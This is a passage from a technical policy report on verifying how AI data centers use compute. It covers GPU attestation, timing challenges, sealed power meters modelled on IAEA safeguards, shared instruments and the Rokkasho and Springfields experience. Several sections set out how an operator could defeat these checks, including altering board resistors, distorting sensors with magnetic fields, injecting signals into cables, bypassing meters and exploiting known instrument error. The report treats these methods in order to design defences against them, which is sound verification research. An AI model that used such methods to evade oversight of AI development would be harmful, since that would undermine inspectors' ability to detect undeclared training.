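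| Software on the server | Simplest for outside developers to create | Relies on security features the server already has |

For built-in hardware, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. A change begun in January 2027 would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Their goal is large-scale deployment by 2027, so they pay particular attention to faster options.

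One promising option, in their view, is to modify the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to other servers. The modified controller would act as the guarantee processor and see the data directly, so the inspectorate wouldn't have to trust the accelerator's internal operation. Outside companies might be able to build it without the accelerator maker's help.

### Timing the chip instead of trusting its counters

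Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted hardware. In their scheme, the inspectorate sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took, because other work on the same chip delays the answer. An operator who falsified every counter would still have to return a correct answer on time.

They tested four kinds of task:

- In a hash puzzle, the chip tries inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. The puzzle uses a lot of memory, which makes it expensive to solve on other kinds of hardware.
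- In a sequential task, the chip squares a large number again and again. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the chain.
- In a matrix puzzle, the chip multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores.
- In a memory test, the chip stores a large block of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable moments, the inspectorate sends a nonce, and the chip has to compute a hash from the nonce and the stored data.

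The inspectorate can check a matrix answer without repeating the multiplication. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, it picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one such check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five checks in the experiment. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. Rounding on a GPU can make a correct answer fail, so the comparison has to allow a small tolerance or use exact whole-number arithmetic.

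As expected, hash puzzles on an NVIDIA T4, an older data-center card, took somewhat longer while a small language model ran on the same chip, and longer still with a larger model that used about 9 GB of memory. On an H100, larger models also slowed the matrix puzzles more.

The memory test, which used a 60 GB block of data on an H100, gave the clearest result. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's memory instead of the GPU's, because the data had to cross a slower connection. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the block, so part of the block spilled into the server's memory and the answers were visibly late.

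The first three tasks burden honest operators because they run continuously and noticeably slow the chip's ordinary work. The memory test has little effect on speed or power, but its block takes up three-quarters of the memory of an 80 GB H100, so the test suits a chip that the operator declares idle better than one that serves a large model.

Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no false-alarm rates. Hash puzzles give noisy results because the solving time depends on luck, and its standard deviation is as large as its average. Suppose an inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. With 20 answers, about the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, the inspector could reliably detect only a chip that had lost about half its speed. Detecting a 10% loss would take nearly 1,000 answers. In the memory test, the 350-millisecond delay applies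 when the whole block has moved, and an operator who moved only a small part might cause a delay too short to notice.

Another GPU of the same model could also answer in place of the one under test. Monfared and colleagues propose to identify the GPU model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but these don't distinguish one H100 from another. Their scheme accepts this substitution, but an inspectorate couldn't, because the operator could use an idle chip to answer for a busy one. The inspectorate could challenge every chip in the hall at once, but the operator might have spare chips elsewhere. A late answer shows only that the chip is busy, not whether it is being used for training or for serving users.

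### A valid signature on a false reading

Even if a GPU had all three of Rahman and Tajdari's protections, an altered resistor on its board would produce the wrong voltage, and the GPU would put a valid signature on the wrong power reading. O'Gara and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody should trust a secure cryptographic module's output if someone has corrupted its input, even if the module processes that input perfectly.

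Petrie and colleagues would enclose the accelerator's memory and other components along with the chip, so an attacker would have to open the enclosure to reach a sensor on the board. Counters inside the chip are even harder to reach. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the tools for examining and altering finished chips are becoming cheaper, but an operator would have to repeat the work on each chip it altered. If the operator altered 1,000 chips, a tenth of those in the hall, and inspectors took 30 at random, the chance of missing every altered chip would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Sampling helps only if the inspectors can recognize the alteration.

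Another defense is to compare the signed value with an outside measurement. On Rahman and Tajdari's desktop computer, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each watt that the GPU reported during ordinary work. If the GPU reported only half its true power, that figure would be about 1.9. But it also reached 1.5 when they included disguised training, because some of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy. An inspector would therefore need to rule out other causes of an unusual ratio before blaming the sensor.

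### Trust in the chip maker

Attestation also moves trust from the operator to the chip maker. With Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA issues the certificates, writes the firmware, produces the reference values and runs the service that decides whether a GPU passes. A Chinese inspectorate would have to trust an American company, which it might be unwilling to do, just as an American inspectorate might be unwilling to rely on Huawei.

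Operators have their own reasons to distrust guarantee processors. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way to decrypt voice calls. O'Gara and colleagues recall that it was widely criticized and never came into general use. When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software, it stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A guarantee processor that can disable an accelerator would be hard to reconcile with that statement. Petrie and colleagues answer that states could use the processors for verification alone, or require several governments to approve any rule that the processors enforce. The researchers also propose isolating the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

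To make the hardware itself acceptable, they propose publishing the full design, monitoring the supply chain to the satisfaction of every party, and taking sample components apart to compare them with the design. A hidden flaw in the design would be in every sample, but inspectors would have to recognize it, and O'Gara and colleagues note that malicious circuits become harder to find as chips grow more complex. If someone has altered only 1% of the components, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one.

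A separate guarantee processor would make inspection easier, since it could be a simpler chip with a public design while the accelerator's design stayed secret. Petrie and colleagues concede that the first systems in international use would not be entirely trustworthy, because no other country would have watched the chips being made. They propose relying on these systems temporarily, alongside physical inspections, whistleblowers and espionage, while an international body develops a replacement.

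## How a sealed meter can be defeated and how inspectorates detect it

An inspectorate that installs its own meter doesn't have to trust the chip maker, but the meter stays in the operator's building for months at a time with no inspector present. Nuclear inspectorates face the same problem and seal their equipment. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) compares a seal to the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, which can't stop someone from adulterating the medicine but can alert the buyer. A seal is useful only if somebody examines it closely enough to notice a careful repair or a copy before relying on what is inside.

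### The main kinds of seal

The IAEA requires inspectors to examine the container, the wire or fiber that holds it shut, and the seal that joins the ends. An undamaged seal means little if someone has cut and rejoined the wire or made a hole in the back of the container.

The IAEA's most common seal is the metal cap, a coin-sized device of copper and brass. The IAEA adapted it in 1966 from a seal of the US tax authority, according to *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), an overview by Sandia National Laboratories, a US laboratory that develops such equipment. Before a cap goes into the field, staff scratch its inside surface, melt solder onto it and photograph the result. The inspector loops a wire around the item, puts the ends in the base and snaps on the cap. At a later visit, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the marks with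 the photograph, since a counterfeit would have different scratches.

The IAEA's *Small Device Big Effect* reports that more than 17,000 passive seals were verified in 2021. Heidi Smartt, a Sandia researcher, told Nuclear Engineering International that the materials for a metal cap seal cost perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes about two staff members. She also said that looking for signs of tampering is relatively subjective.

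| Seal | What closes it | How inspectors verify it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Wire between two metal cups | Comparison with a photograph in Vienna | New seal after every check |
| Field-verifiable passive seal | Wire through a body with an etched pattern | Photographs on site, compared with three reference photographs | No battery or maintenance |
| COBRA | Bundle of plastic fibers, some of which a blade cuts at random | Photograph on site of the light passing through the bundle | No battery |
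| Electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) | Optical fiber carrying light pulses | Log of openings, read on site or remotely | Reusable; main batteries last two or three years |
| Remotely monitored sealing array | Optical fiber loop | Encrypted radio messages | Battery lasts four to five years |
| Adhesive seal | Tape that deforms when someone removes it | Inspection for damage | For 24 hours or less |

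In 2022 the IAEA was testing the field-verifiable seal, with wider use planned from 2023 and the eventual replacement of all metal caps.

A passive seal has no power source and can show that someone opened the loop but not when. An active seal also records the time. The EOSS, for example, sends a pulse of light around its fiber about every 125 milliseconds and stores the time, date and duration of each opening. The fiber's core is 9 thousandths of a millimeter across, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice it between two pulses. If an inspector finds a passive seal broken after 90 days, all 90 days of meter readings are in doubt. With an active seal, only the readings from the recorded opening onward are in doubt, provided nobody has also tampered with the seal.

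White and colleagues recommend replacing seals periodically even if they look intact, because an adversary has longer to plan an attack on a seal that stays in place. The same reasoning applies to seal designs, and the metal cap seal has been in use for well over 45 years. But a new design can produce false alarms. Sandia's experimental Puck seal turns black when air enters it. Of 83 prototypes, 5 changed color before testing began although nobody had tampered with them. Others darkened so much within three or four months at room temperature that an inspector might have suspected tampering. An inspectorate with hundreds of meters would have to investigate each false alarm.

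### The box around the meter

A seal on a door doesn't reveal a hole drilled through the side of the box. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, describe several ways to make the box show an entry. The shell can be made of a material that is hard to repair invisibly, such as glass, ceramic or anodized aluminum. Glass and ceramic shatter, and a cut in anodized aluminum stands out because the surface layer has a different texture from the metal beneath. The walls can contain optical fibers or a conducting layer, with electronics that record a break. A sensor inside can detect light or a change of pressure, but it needs a log that nobody can erase, because an intruder could make the box dark again afterwards.

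Visual checks get harder as the box gets bigger. An inspector with a special reader can check the pattern of metallic particles in a small seal, but Smartt and Gastelum consider this infeasible for a large cabinet panel. Ordinary work in industrial buildings also scratches and dents surfaces, so the inspector has to decide whether a mark came from a trolley or from tampering.

An inspectorate can choose the material and coating of its own enclosure, but an operator may not allow changes to a cabinet that belongs to the facility. If so, inspectors can measure how the cabinet's metal responds to a changing magnetic field and repeat the measurement later, because cutting or rewelding alters the response. Sandia National Laboratories wrote in its 2013 overview that the container is as important as the seal that closes it and that the problem still needed more attention.

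### The adversary the IAEA assumes

How strong these protections need to be depends on who might attack them. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, describe the adversary that the IAEA assumes when it develops equipment, which it calls the "National Level Threat". This adversary:

- knows everything about the system except its passwords and its secret or private cryptographic keys;
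- can probably obtain a copy of the equipment and practice on it;
- can make exact counterfeits of enclosures and other parts damaged in an attempt;
- has complete physical access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including the signal cables;
- can use a state's computers, its cryptographers and software flaws that nobody has made public;
- can measure electromagnetic emissions, for example to learn when the equipment is taking a reading;
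- can change the conditions around the sensor, and has plenty of time to study how the equipment responds.

These assumptions rule out some simple defenses. Keeping the design secret doesn't help if the attacker already knows it, and an attacker who can make an identical box can also copy an engraved serial number. The enclosure therefore needs random features that even its maker couldn't reproduce, and those features must be recorded somewhere the operator can't alter.

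This adversary seems about right for an agreement between rival states, since a government might help its own companies evade the rules. It may be slightly too strong for a national regulator checking a private company. The company would control the building and could probably buy the same model of meter, but it would be less likely to have a state's cryptographers or a workshop that can copy an enclosure exactly.

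Tolk and Zendel add that people often ask whether anyone has tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. Without adequate protections, they write, the only valid answer is "I don't know".

### How a meter can fail

Someone who opens a meter's enclosure can alter the electronics or copy the keys. Besides the marks on its shell, the EOSS seal has switches that detect opening and, across the inside of its housing, a foil of very fine wires that detects drilling. When either responds, the seal erases its keys and can no longer produce valid data. An internal emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, powers the erasure even if someone has disconnected the main supply.

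An adversary can leave the enclosure untouched and change what the sensor measures. In a nuclear plant, that could mean placing shielding or an extra radiation source near a detector. Similarly, a strong magnetic field or unusual heat could distort a current sensor's measurements. The meter would then produce a false reading with a valid signature. Magnetic shielding helps, as does pairing sensors that work on different principles, such as an iron-cored current transformer and an iron-free Rogowski coil, because the same disturbance is unlikely to affect both equally. Instruments inside the enclosure can also record its temperature and magnetic field.

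If the sensor and the signing electronics are in separate boxes, someone can change the signal on the cable between them.

**Bypassed meter.** Even a working meter does not record a load that draws power from an undeclared feed, so inspectors have to check the wiring as well as the meter.

A meter's calibration can drift as its components age, without any tampering. Inspectors check for this by comparing the meter with a reference instrument on the same load. Suppose a hall of 10,000 accelerators draws a steady 12.5 MW and its meter reads 0.2% lower than it did 90 days earlier. The missing energy is at most 54 MWh, enough for about 10²³ operations at 2 picojoules each, or 1% of the European threshold. A sudden jump of several percent in the error is more suspicious, although a damaged component could also cause one.

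An operator could cut the meter's power and blame an outage. The IAEA gives unattended systems a backup supply for short interruptions and stores the data on site, so a broken network connection delays the readings without erasing them. It also runs each system at headquarters for at least 90 days before installation to find faulty parts and configuration errors. A power meter's running energy total would include energy used during a gap in transmission, but not energy used while the meter was off.

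**Compromise before installation or during repair.** *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, examines where an adversary could reach equipment between its specification and its retirement. Safeguards equipment has few buyers, so orders reveal who will use it and make it easier to target. An insider could change a design file, a supplier could deliver a corrupted part, or someone could intercept the finished device in transit. A unit sent back to the vendor for repair could return with altered hardware.

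Haddal and colleagues suggest auditing designers and manufacturers, inspecting equipment for parts that were not in the design, and collecting it directly from the factory. They recommend checking software against a hash sent by a separate route, so that someone who tampers with the software delivery can't also replace the hash. An independent team reviews each design for vulnerabilities before the IAEA authorizes it, but that review doesn't cover later changes. Haddal and colleagues suggest repeating it after every modification. This could conflict with the need to install security updates quickly, since authorizing new equipment can take years.

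### Why the meter has to sign inside the enclosure

The IAEA assumes that the operator has access to the cables, and for a meter this is probably its most important assumption. A sensor produces a small voltage or a stream of numbers, and nothing in either shows where it came from. If the signing computer were at the other end of a ten-meter cable, the operator could feed a false signal into the cable and the computer would sign it. Tolk and Zendel therefore require the data to be authenticated before an adversary can modify it, and they also put the sensors and data cables inside tamper-indicating enclosures.

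Once the data are signed, ordinary equipment can carry them the rest of the way. Sandia National Laboratories describes a layout in which an enclosure holds the sensor, its electronics and the unit that digitizes and authenticates the data, while the network hardware and the computer that collects the data can be commercial products. An operator who controls the network can still delay or block messages, but can't change them without invalidating the signature. Each message also carries a time or a counter, so a replayed message would be out of sequence.

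Where the sensor can't be in the same box as the signing unit, the IAEA runs the cable through metal conduit, which an inspector examines by eye. Sandia National Laboratories noted in 2013 that this inspection needed a better method. Conduit adds surface to check, and in an electrical room some of it might run above a ceiling or behind a cabinet.

A signature doesn't hide the reading from the operator. Tolk and Zendel treat any unencrypted data that leave the enclosure as shared with the operator. This sharing is a problem even if the operator can't alter the data, because the IAEA warns that someone who studies an instrument's errors for long enough may be able to predict them. Data may therefore have to stay confidential until the next recalibration, which changes the error the operator has learned.

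### How the checks support one another

The IAEA's unattended instruments also transmit state-of-health data on battery level, equipment temperature, failures and signs of tampering. A computer collects the data from remote systems every night, and technicians normally review it daily, although the review can be up to three working days late. They can often repair a fault before it stops the measurement.

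State-of-health messages need the same signature as the measurements, or an operator could replace a tampering alarm with a normal report. Many also need encryption, because an adversary who read that a backup battery had failed would know when cutting the main power supply would do the most damage. The IAEA keeps this information confidential at least until the fault is repaired.

Cameras can record what happens around a sealed meter. Sandia National Laboratories recommends an interval between pictures shorter than the fastest possible removal of nuclear material. For a meter, the equivalent limit is the shortest time in which someone could reach the enclosure, interfere with it and leave. An electronic seal can also trigger a camera when it opens.

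Suppose one rack's power reading falls by a third at two in the morning and stays low. The state-of-health data show a closed enclosure and a normal temperature, the camera shows nobody near the rack, and the meter matches the reference instrument at the next visit. The drop was probably a real change in load, though a temporary outside influence is still possible. If instead the camera shows a technician at the enclosure and the meter now reads 30% low against the reference, the inspector has good reason to distrust every reading since that night. If that night's pictures were missing, the inspector could not tell whether the drop was real.

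Using several checks works only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A camera, a meter and a seal that share one power supply would all stop working if it failed. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records the approval of a dual containment and surveillance system, which uses two independent measures, at a storage facility in Brazil. The IAEA also approved routine remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

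### Putting a sealed meter on a rack

The nuclear guidance wasn't written for server racks, so applying it to an AI data center is a matter of inference.

The enclosure could surround the whole rack or only the meter. Sealing the rack would keep undeclared cables out, but a technician would have to break the seal to replace a fan or a failed accelerator. The 10,000 accelerators occupy about 313 racks, so if each rack needed one repair a month, an inspector would have to deal with roughly ten opened racks a day.

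A small box where each power feed enters the rack seems more practical. It would contain the current sensors, voltage connections, signing electronics and a backup battery, and the power cable would pass through it. Technicians could then service the servers without touching the meter. A small box also fits Tolk and Zendel's advice to minimize the surface that needs inspection. Its weakness is that another feed could join between the box and the rack's power supplies, so that stretch should be short and visible, and inspectors should photograph it.

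Some maintenance, such as replacing a damaged supply cable, would still affect the meter. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, the IAEA allows operators to apply seals on their own or to remove them, but not both. An operator who could do both might open the equipment and reseal it between visits. For a data center, this suggests keeping spare meters that the inspectorate has already calibrated and sealed. When a feed needs work, a technician could disconnect the old meter in view of a camera, fit a spare and store the old one, still sealed, for the inspector.

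Parts that wear out should be accessible without opening the core. The EOSS has its main batteries in an outer compartment, so IAEA staff can replace them without exposing the security-sensitive electronics. The IAEA's newer cameras also let third parties replace parts around a sealed core without compromising the authenticity of the data.

Heat is another constraint, because the air behind a working rack is warm. The IAEA's 1998 requirements for electronic seals included operation up to 75 °C, which should be enough. Some newer passive materials tolerate less heat. Puck seals darkened within four days at 55 °C, though not at 40 °C.

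How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly an operator could do something important between visits. The IAEA likewise checks nuclear material more often and more intensively where a state could reach a weapon sooner. If the accelerators in the hall are H100-class chips running at 35% of peak, they perform about 3 × 10²³ operations a day and would reach the European threshold in 33 days. If the meters transmit nothing and have only passive seals, even monthly visits would leave little margin. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 locations, or a little over two per location on average.

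With daily signed data and active seals, inspectors could visit much less often. Even if a weekend stretched a three-day review delay to five days, the hall could perform only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations before anyone noticed that the meters had stopped reporting. Inspectors would still have to visit to look at the enclosures, follow the cables and repeat the calibration. Four visits a year might be a reasonable start, though no field experience supports that number. If a visit revealed tampering that the electronics had missed, up to three months of readings from the affected racks would be in doubt. For 16 racks holding 512 accelerators, those readings would cover about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 14% of the European threshold.

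At ten minutes each, checking all of the roughly 630 rack meters would take one inspector about 105 hours per visit. A random sample of 60 would take ten hours. If an operator had altered both meters on each of those 16 racks, the sample would include at least one of the 32 altered meters about 96% of the time.

One hall would still be a large undertaking by nuclear standards, because it would have more meters than the roughly 400 radiation and other sensors from which the IAEA has reported receiving data worldwide. An inspectorate might therefore start with the dozen or so meters on the main panels, which one inspector could examine in two hours, and add rack meters later where the hall's total left something unexplained.

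## Shared instruments and what makes a measurement independent

The operator of a large AI hall already measures much of what an inspectorate would want to know about the hall's electricity use. Racks record their own power draw, and each accelerator has a sensor on its board. About 630 sealed rack meters would duplicate these measurements, and inspectors would have to visit the meters. The alternative is joint use, in which one instrument serves both the operator and the inspectorate under agreed safeguards. The IAEA has tried this at nuclear plants, with mixed results.

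### Reasons for and against sharing

The IAEA's standard agreement with states requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material and to avoid unnecessary duplication. Tolk and Zendel also give practical reasons for sharing instruments. An operator's instrument may supply data that the IAEA couldn't easily get with its own equipment. The two sides can share the cost of buying and maintaining it, and the operator has fewer outside devices in its plant. Inspectors also receive less radiation, the only one of these benefits that wouldn't apply in a data center. Finch, Hamel and colleagues add in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (2019) that the IAEA's workload is growing faster than its budget.

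Tolk and Zendel list just as many drawbacks. Outsiders may doubt a conclusion that rests on equipment the inspected party also uses, and the IAEA may find it hard to show that the data are genuine. An operator who knows the instrument's exact performance or sees its readings can defeat it more easily. The protections the IAEA has to add may cost more than sharing saves.

An accelerator's power sensor has most of these drawbacks. The operator can study the sensor for months on its own chips and sees each reading before anyone else.

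### The IAEA's conditions

The IAEA therefore shares equipment only on certain conditions. The Deputy Director General in charge of safeguards must approve each arrangement. Specialists look for vulnerabilities in the system as the parties will use it, in addition to the review that any new IAEA instrument goes through. The equipment stays under an IAEA seal or a seal common to both parties, and the operator may handle it only when IAEA staff are present. The IAEA approves and installs all upgrades and software patches. If an instrument falls short of the requirements, the parties must agree on measures to compensate.

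The condition on software would be the hardest to meet for accelerators. NVIDIA changed the averaging window of its standard power reading twice within a few driver versions in 2023. Under joint use, an inspectorate would have to review each new driver, even an urgent security fix, before the operator could install it on 10,000 chips. A rack meter's software probably changes much less often, so rack meters are better candidates for sharing.

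Tolk and Zendel report that the IAEA's partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that this trust would in many cases let partners alter the equipment or the data, and that only a directive from the IAEA's Director General could grant it. Without that directive, the IAEA has to treat the partner as a potential adversary with the capabilities it assumes a state has. It may still use data from an operator's unprotected instruments, but only as additional information to check for consistency.

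### Why the operator has to declare first

Under IAEA policy, an operator should not see shared readings until it has made its declaration. Every instrument has some error, and an operator that knows the error can exploit it in its declaration.

Suppose the hall of 10,000 accelerators draws 12.5 MW and so uses 9,000 MWh in thirty days. The inspectorate's meter may be off by up to 0.2%, and a declaration passes if the declared work accounts for at least 99% of the metered energy. An operator that must declare before seeing the meter reading has to allow for a reading as high as 9,018 MWh. To be sure of passing, it must account for at least 8,928 MWh, which leaves 72 MWh for hidden work. If the operator has already seen a low reading of 8,982 MWh, it needs to account for only 8,892 MWh and can hide 108 MWh.

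In general, if the error is at most a fraction *e* in either direction,

value of seeing the reading first ≈ 2 × *e* × energy used.

Here that is 36 MWh, enough for at most about 6.5 × 10²² operations at 2 picojoules each, which is less than 1% of the European threshold. The accelerators' own sensors are less accurate. If they all shared an unknown error of up to 5%, the advantage would be roughly 500 MWh on the 5,040 MWh that the chips use in a month, enough for about 9 × 10²³ operations.

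The same reasoning applies to alarms. When one instrument triggers another, such as a motion sensor that starts a camera, the IAEA masks the trigger signal so that nobody can work out the sensor's sensitivity. An operator who could see when Kimpson's current monitor raised an alarm could test disguises on a single chip until one raised no alarm.

An operator often can't wait for its readings, however, because it needs live power data to keep a hall within the limits of its electricity supply. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, conclude that joint use may be unsuitable where the delay causes the operator significant problems. The operator could instead declare each job before it starts, when there are no readings yet, but it would then have to explain each change of plan.

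### Copying the operator's signal

The operator could also keep its instrument and its live data while the inspectorate receives a protected copy. Sandia National Laboratories developed a device for this purpose with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) is a small box in the cable between an operator's sensor and the operator's computer. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, describe how it works:

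1. The operator's signal passes through the box on continuous wires.
2. A separate circuit reads the signal through resistors and an electrical isolation barrier, which keep the box from sending anything back.
3. A small computer divides the data into packets and adds the time and the box's identity.
4. It signs and encrypts each packet and sends it to the inspectorate's computer.

Sandia recommends placing the box as close to the sensor as possible. An operator can still change the signal before it reaches the box, and the box would then sign the altered data.

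Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, list what each side required. The operator wanted a box that never interferes with the signal, even when it breaks, and that inspectors can't use to control the plant's instruments. It also wanted to be able to bypass the box at any time and for any reason. The inspectors wanted an exact, complete and confidential copy of the signal that they could interpret and nobody could tamper with.

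These requirements partly conflict. Every bypass leaves a gap in the inspectors' copy, whatever the operator's reason. A listen-only box also can't make the sensor resend a garbled message, so a misread bit stays wrong. An error would hardly matter in the last digit of a weight, but in a barcode it could turn a P into a Q. The researchers never saw such an error in months of testing.

### The Springfields trial

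In 2015 Euratom and Sandia tested two boxes at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel plant in the United Kingdom, at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and the other from a weighing scale. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues (2017), in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, report that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weight events over nine months. All the copied data matched the operator's records. Euratom considered the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work.

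The match is good evidence that the boxes copy accurately, but much weaker evidence that the weights were correct, because the operator's records came from the same instruments. The box for the scale copied the output of the weighing terminal, which displays and sends the weight. The terminal sent a reading only when the plant's system requested one, so if the operator had put a cylinder on the scale without requesting a reading, the inspectors would have received nothing, even though the scale measured continuously.

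Inspectors also needed time and context to interpret the copies, because a single weight doesn't show whether a cylinder is full or empty, or arriving or leaving. Once the same barcodes have appeared several times, inspectors can calculate net weights and estimate how long each cylinder stays in the plant.

The trial exposed some defects in the boxes. According to Hymel and Thomas, the clock reset whenever a box lost power, and the cryptographic keys had no tamper-indicating enclosure. A box also couldn't detect when someone disconnected the operator's signal cable, so an inspector who received no weights for a day could not have told from the box alone whether the scale was idle or disconnected.

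The next version detects a disconnected cable, keeps time on battery power and destroys its keys within about 50 millionths of a second of detecting tampering. Its parts cost about $366 per box in a batch of ten. At that price, parts for the hall's 630 rack feeds would cost about $230,000. The box can copy up to 1.5 megabits a second, far more than a rack meter needs to send one reading a second. Kimpson's digitizer took about 200,000 samples a second, which at 16 bits each would be 3.2 megabits a second, more than this version can copy.

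The ideal place to copy an accelerator's power signal would be just after the shunt resistors. That connection runs across the circuit board, so there is no cable in which to insert a box, and the board's maker would have to redesign the board. Copying the signal from a rack's power-distribution unit is easier because the unit has a data output. But the engineers of the 100 MW cluster found that power supplies in their racks systematically overestimated the true draw. A box would have copied those wrong readings exactly, so the inspectorate would still have to calibrate the operator's instrument.

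*Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) presents the system as a complement to the inspectorate's own instruments, not a replacement. Suggested uses include older plants and places with no room for a second instrument, such as cranes and scales. Many racks in existing data centers probably fit that description.

### Rokkasho

The IAEA's largest experiment with shared instruments was at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts advised on how to inspect a plant that size. They preferred independent instruments in principle but accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to use the operator's because of shortages of money and space. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, also saw advantages in sharing. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing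 Plant* (2019), it studied ways to reduce the cost of installing and maintaining inspection systems and adopted signal splitting, which sends the signal from its own equipment to the inspectors as well.

The inspectorates decided tank by tank how much to rely on the operator. Most of the nuclear material passes through the plant in solution, and instruments use pressure readings to calculate how much each tank contains. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that inspectorate-controlled gauges on the 12 most important tanks achieved a volume uncertainty of 0.05%. For 80 other vessels, the inspectors receive a split signal from the operator's gauges.

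Even the 12 separate gauges depend partly on the operator, because they connect to its pressure tubes inside the tanks. On the two most critical tanks, extra instruments check the air flowing through those tubes. Similarly, a sealed power meter measures all the power only if the operator's cables carry all the current past it.

Johnson and Ehinger (2010) explain in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that inspectors also varied their part in the calibration according to each tank's importance. For less important tanks, they used the operator's calibration data. For more important ones, they watched at least one calibration run and recorded their own data, and for the most important, they fully inspected three runs. The work was slow and took a lot of staff. Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues describe a later upgrade that lets inspectors calibrate the IAEA's gauges in place with a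 portable system.

Ehinger and Johnson call trying to rely on shared systems "difficult and expensive". Most of the systems were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. The IAEA planned to share the operator's instrument for measuring waste drums, for example, but couldn't justify the cost of authenticating it, so inspectors check the drums with portable equipment. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the equipment. They strongly recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible, but add that physical constraints will always make some sharing unavoidable.

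That is a judgment in hindsight, since nobody built the plant both ways and compared the costs. Most of the experience also comes from construction and commissioning, because the plant was not yet operating in 2019. But the extra cost came mainly from adding authentication to finished equipment, and data centers that are already running would face the same problem.

### What authentication costs an operator

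Tolk and colleagues describe an installation where long cables ran from the sensors to the electronics that digitized their signals, without tamper-indicating conduit. When the IAEA's requirement for conduit came to light, workers had to fit several hundred meters of it in the finished plant, with sealed junction boxes for pulling the cables through. Inspectors then had to check the conduit and seals periodically. Digitizing the signals closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

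An inspection also takes up the time of the operator's staff, who have to escort the inspectors, and some surfaces may be reachable only from scaffolding. If a shared instrument breaks, only IAEA staff can repair its security-critical parts, though the operator doesn't pay for the repair. If a data center's rack meter failed and the operator relied on it to protect the rack from overload, the operator might have to shut the rack down until an inspector arrived. Copying the signal avoids this problem because the operator can still repair its own sensor. But the operator could alter the sensor during a repair, so the inspectorate would need notice of repairs and a new calibration afterwards.

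Tolk and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the burden:

- Signing the data near the sensor leaves less conduit to inspect. In at least one installation, signed data travels over the host country's network and stays on the host country's computers.
- With several layers of electronic tamper detection, inspectors may need to examine the equipment in person only after something unusual happens.
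- If the operator allows a secure remote connection, the IAEA may be able to install updates without a visit.

Authentication also benefits an honest operator. If an unprotected instrument produces a false reading, the inspectorate may wrongly suspect the operator of diverting material. Similarly, a faulty rack meter in a data center could make ordinary inference look like undeclared work, and an authenticated record would help the operator show that nobody had altered the data.

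### Eight requirements for an independent measurement

The nuclear cases suggest eight things an inspectorate needs before it can treat a measurement as independent.

| Requirement | What it means | What an operator could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The inspectorate owns the instrument and decides when to replace it | Replace the instrument when its readings become inconvenient |
| Design access | Specialists chosen by the inspectorate can study the design and test it for weaknesses | Exploit a flaw or a hidden function that the inspectorate doesn't know about |
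| Installation | The inspectorate's staff install it or watch the installation | Put it where it misses part of the load |
| Calibration | The inspectorate compares it with its own reference | Rely on a constant error that nobody has measured |
| Custody | Seals and tamper detection cover it between visits | Alter it while no inspector is present |
| Signing keys | The private key exists only inside the instrument | Sign invented readings |
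| Reading | The inspectorate receives the complete record directly | Delay or leave out some of the readings |
| Publication | The inspectorate can report a discrepancy without the operator's consent | Keep an accurate finding from having any effect |

The inspectorate should not hold a copy of the private key either. If it did, an operator accused of cheating could reply that the inspectorate had forged the readings. An instrument that generates its own private key and never releases it avoids this dispute.

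Whether an inspectorate can publish a discrepancy depends on the agreement between the parties. If it needs the operator's permission, a better meter would help little.

The other seven requirements separate four arrangements fairly clearly. Raw telemetry is the ordinary log from the operator's software. Attested telemetry assumes chips can sign their readings and prove which firmware produced them. Today's attestation doesn't appear to cover this.

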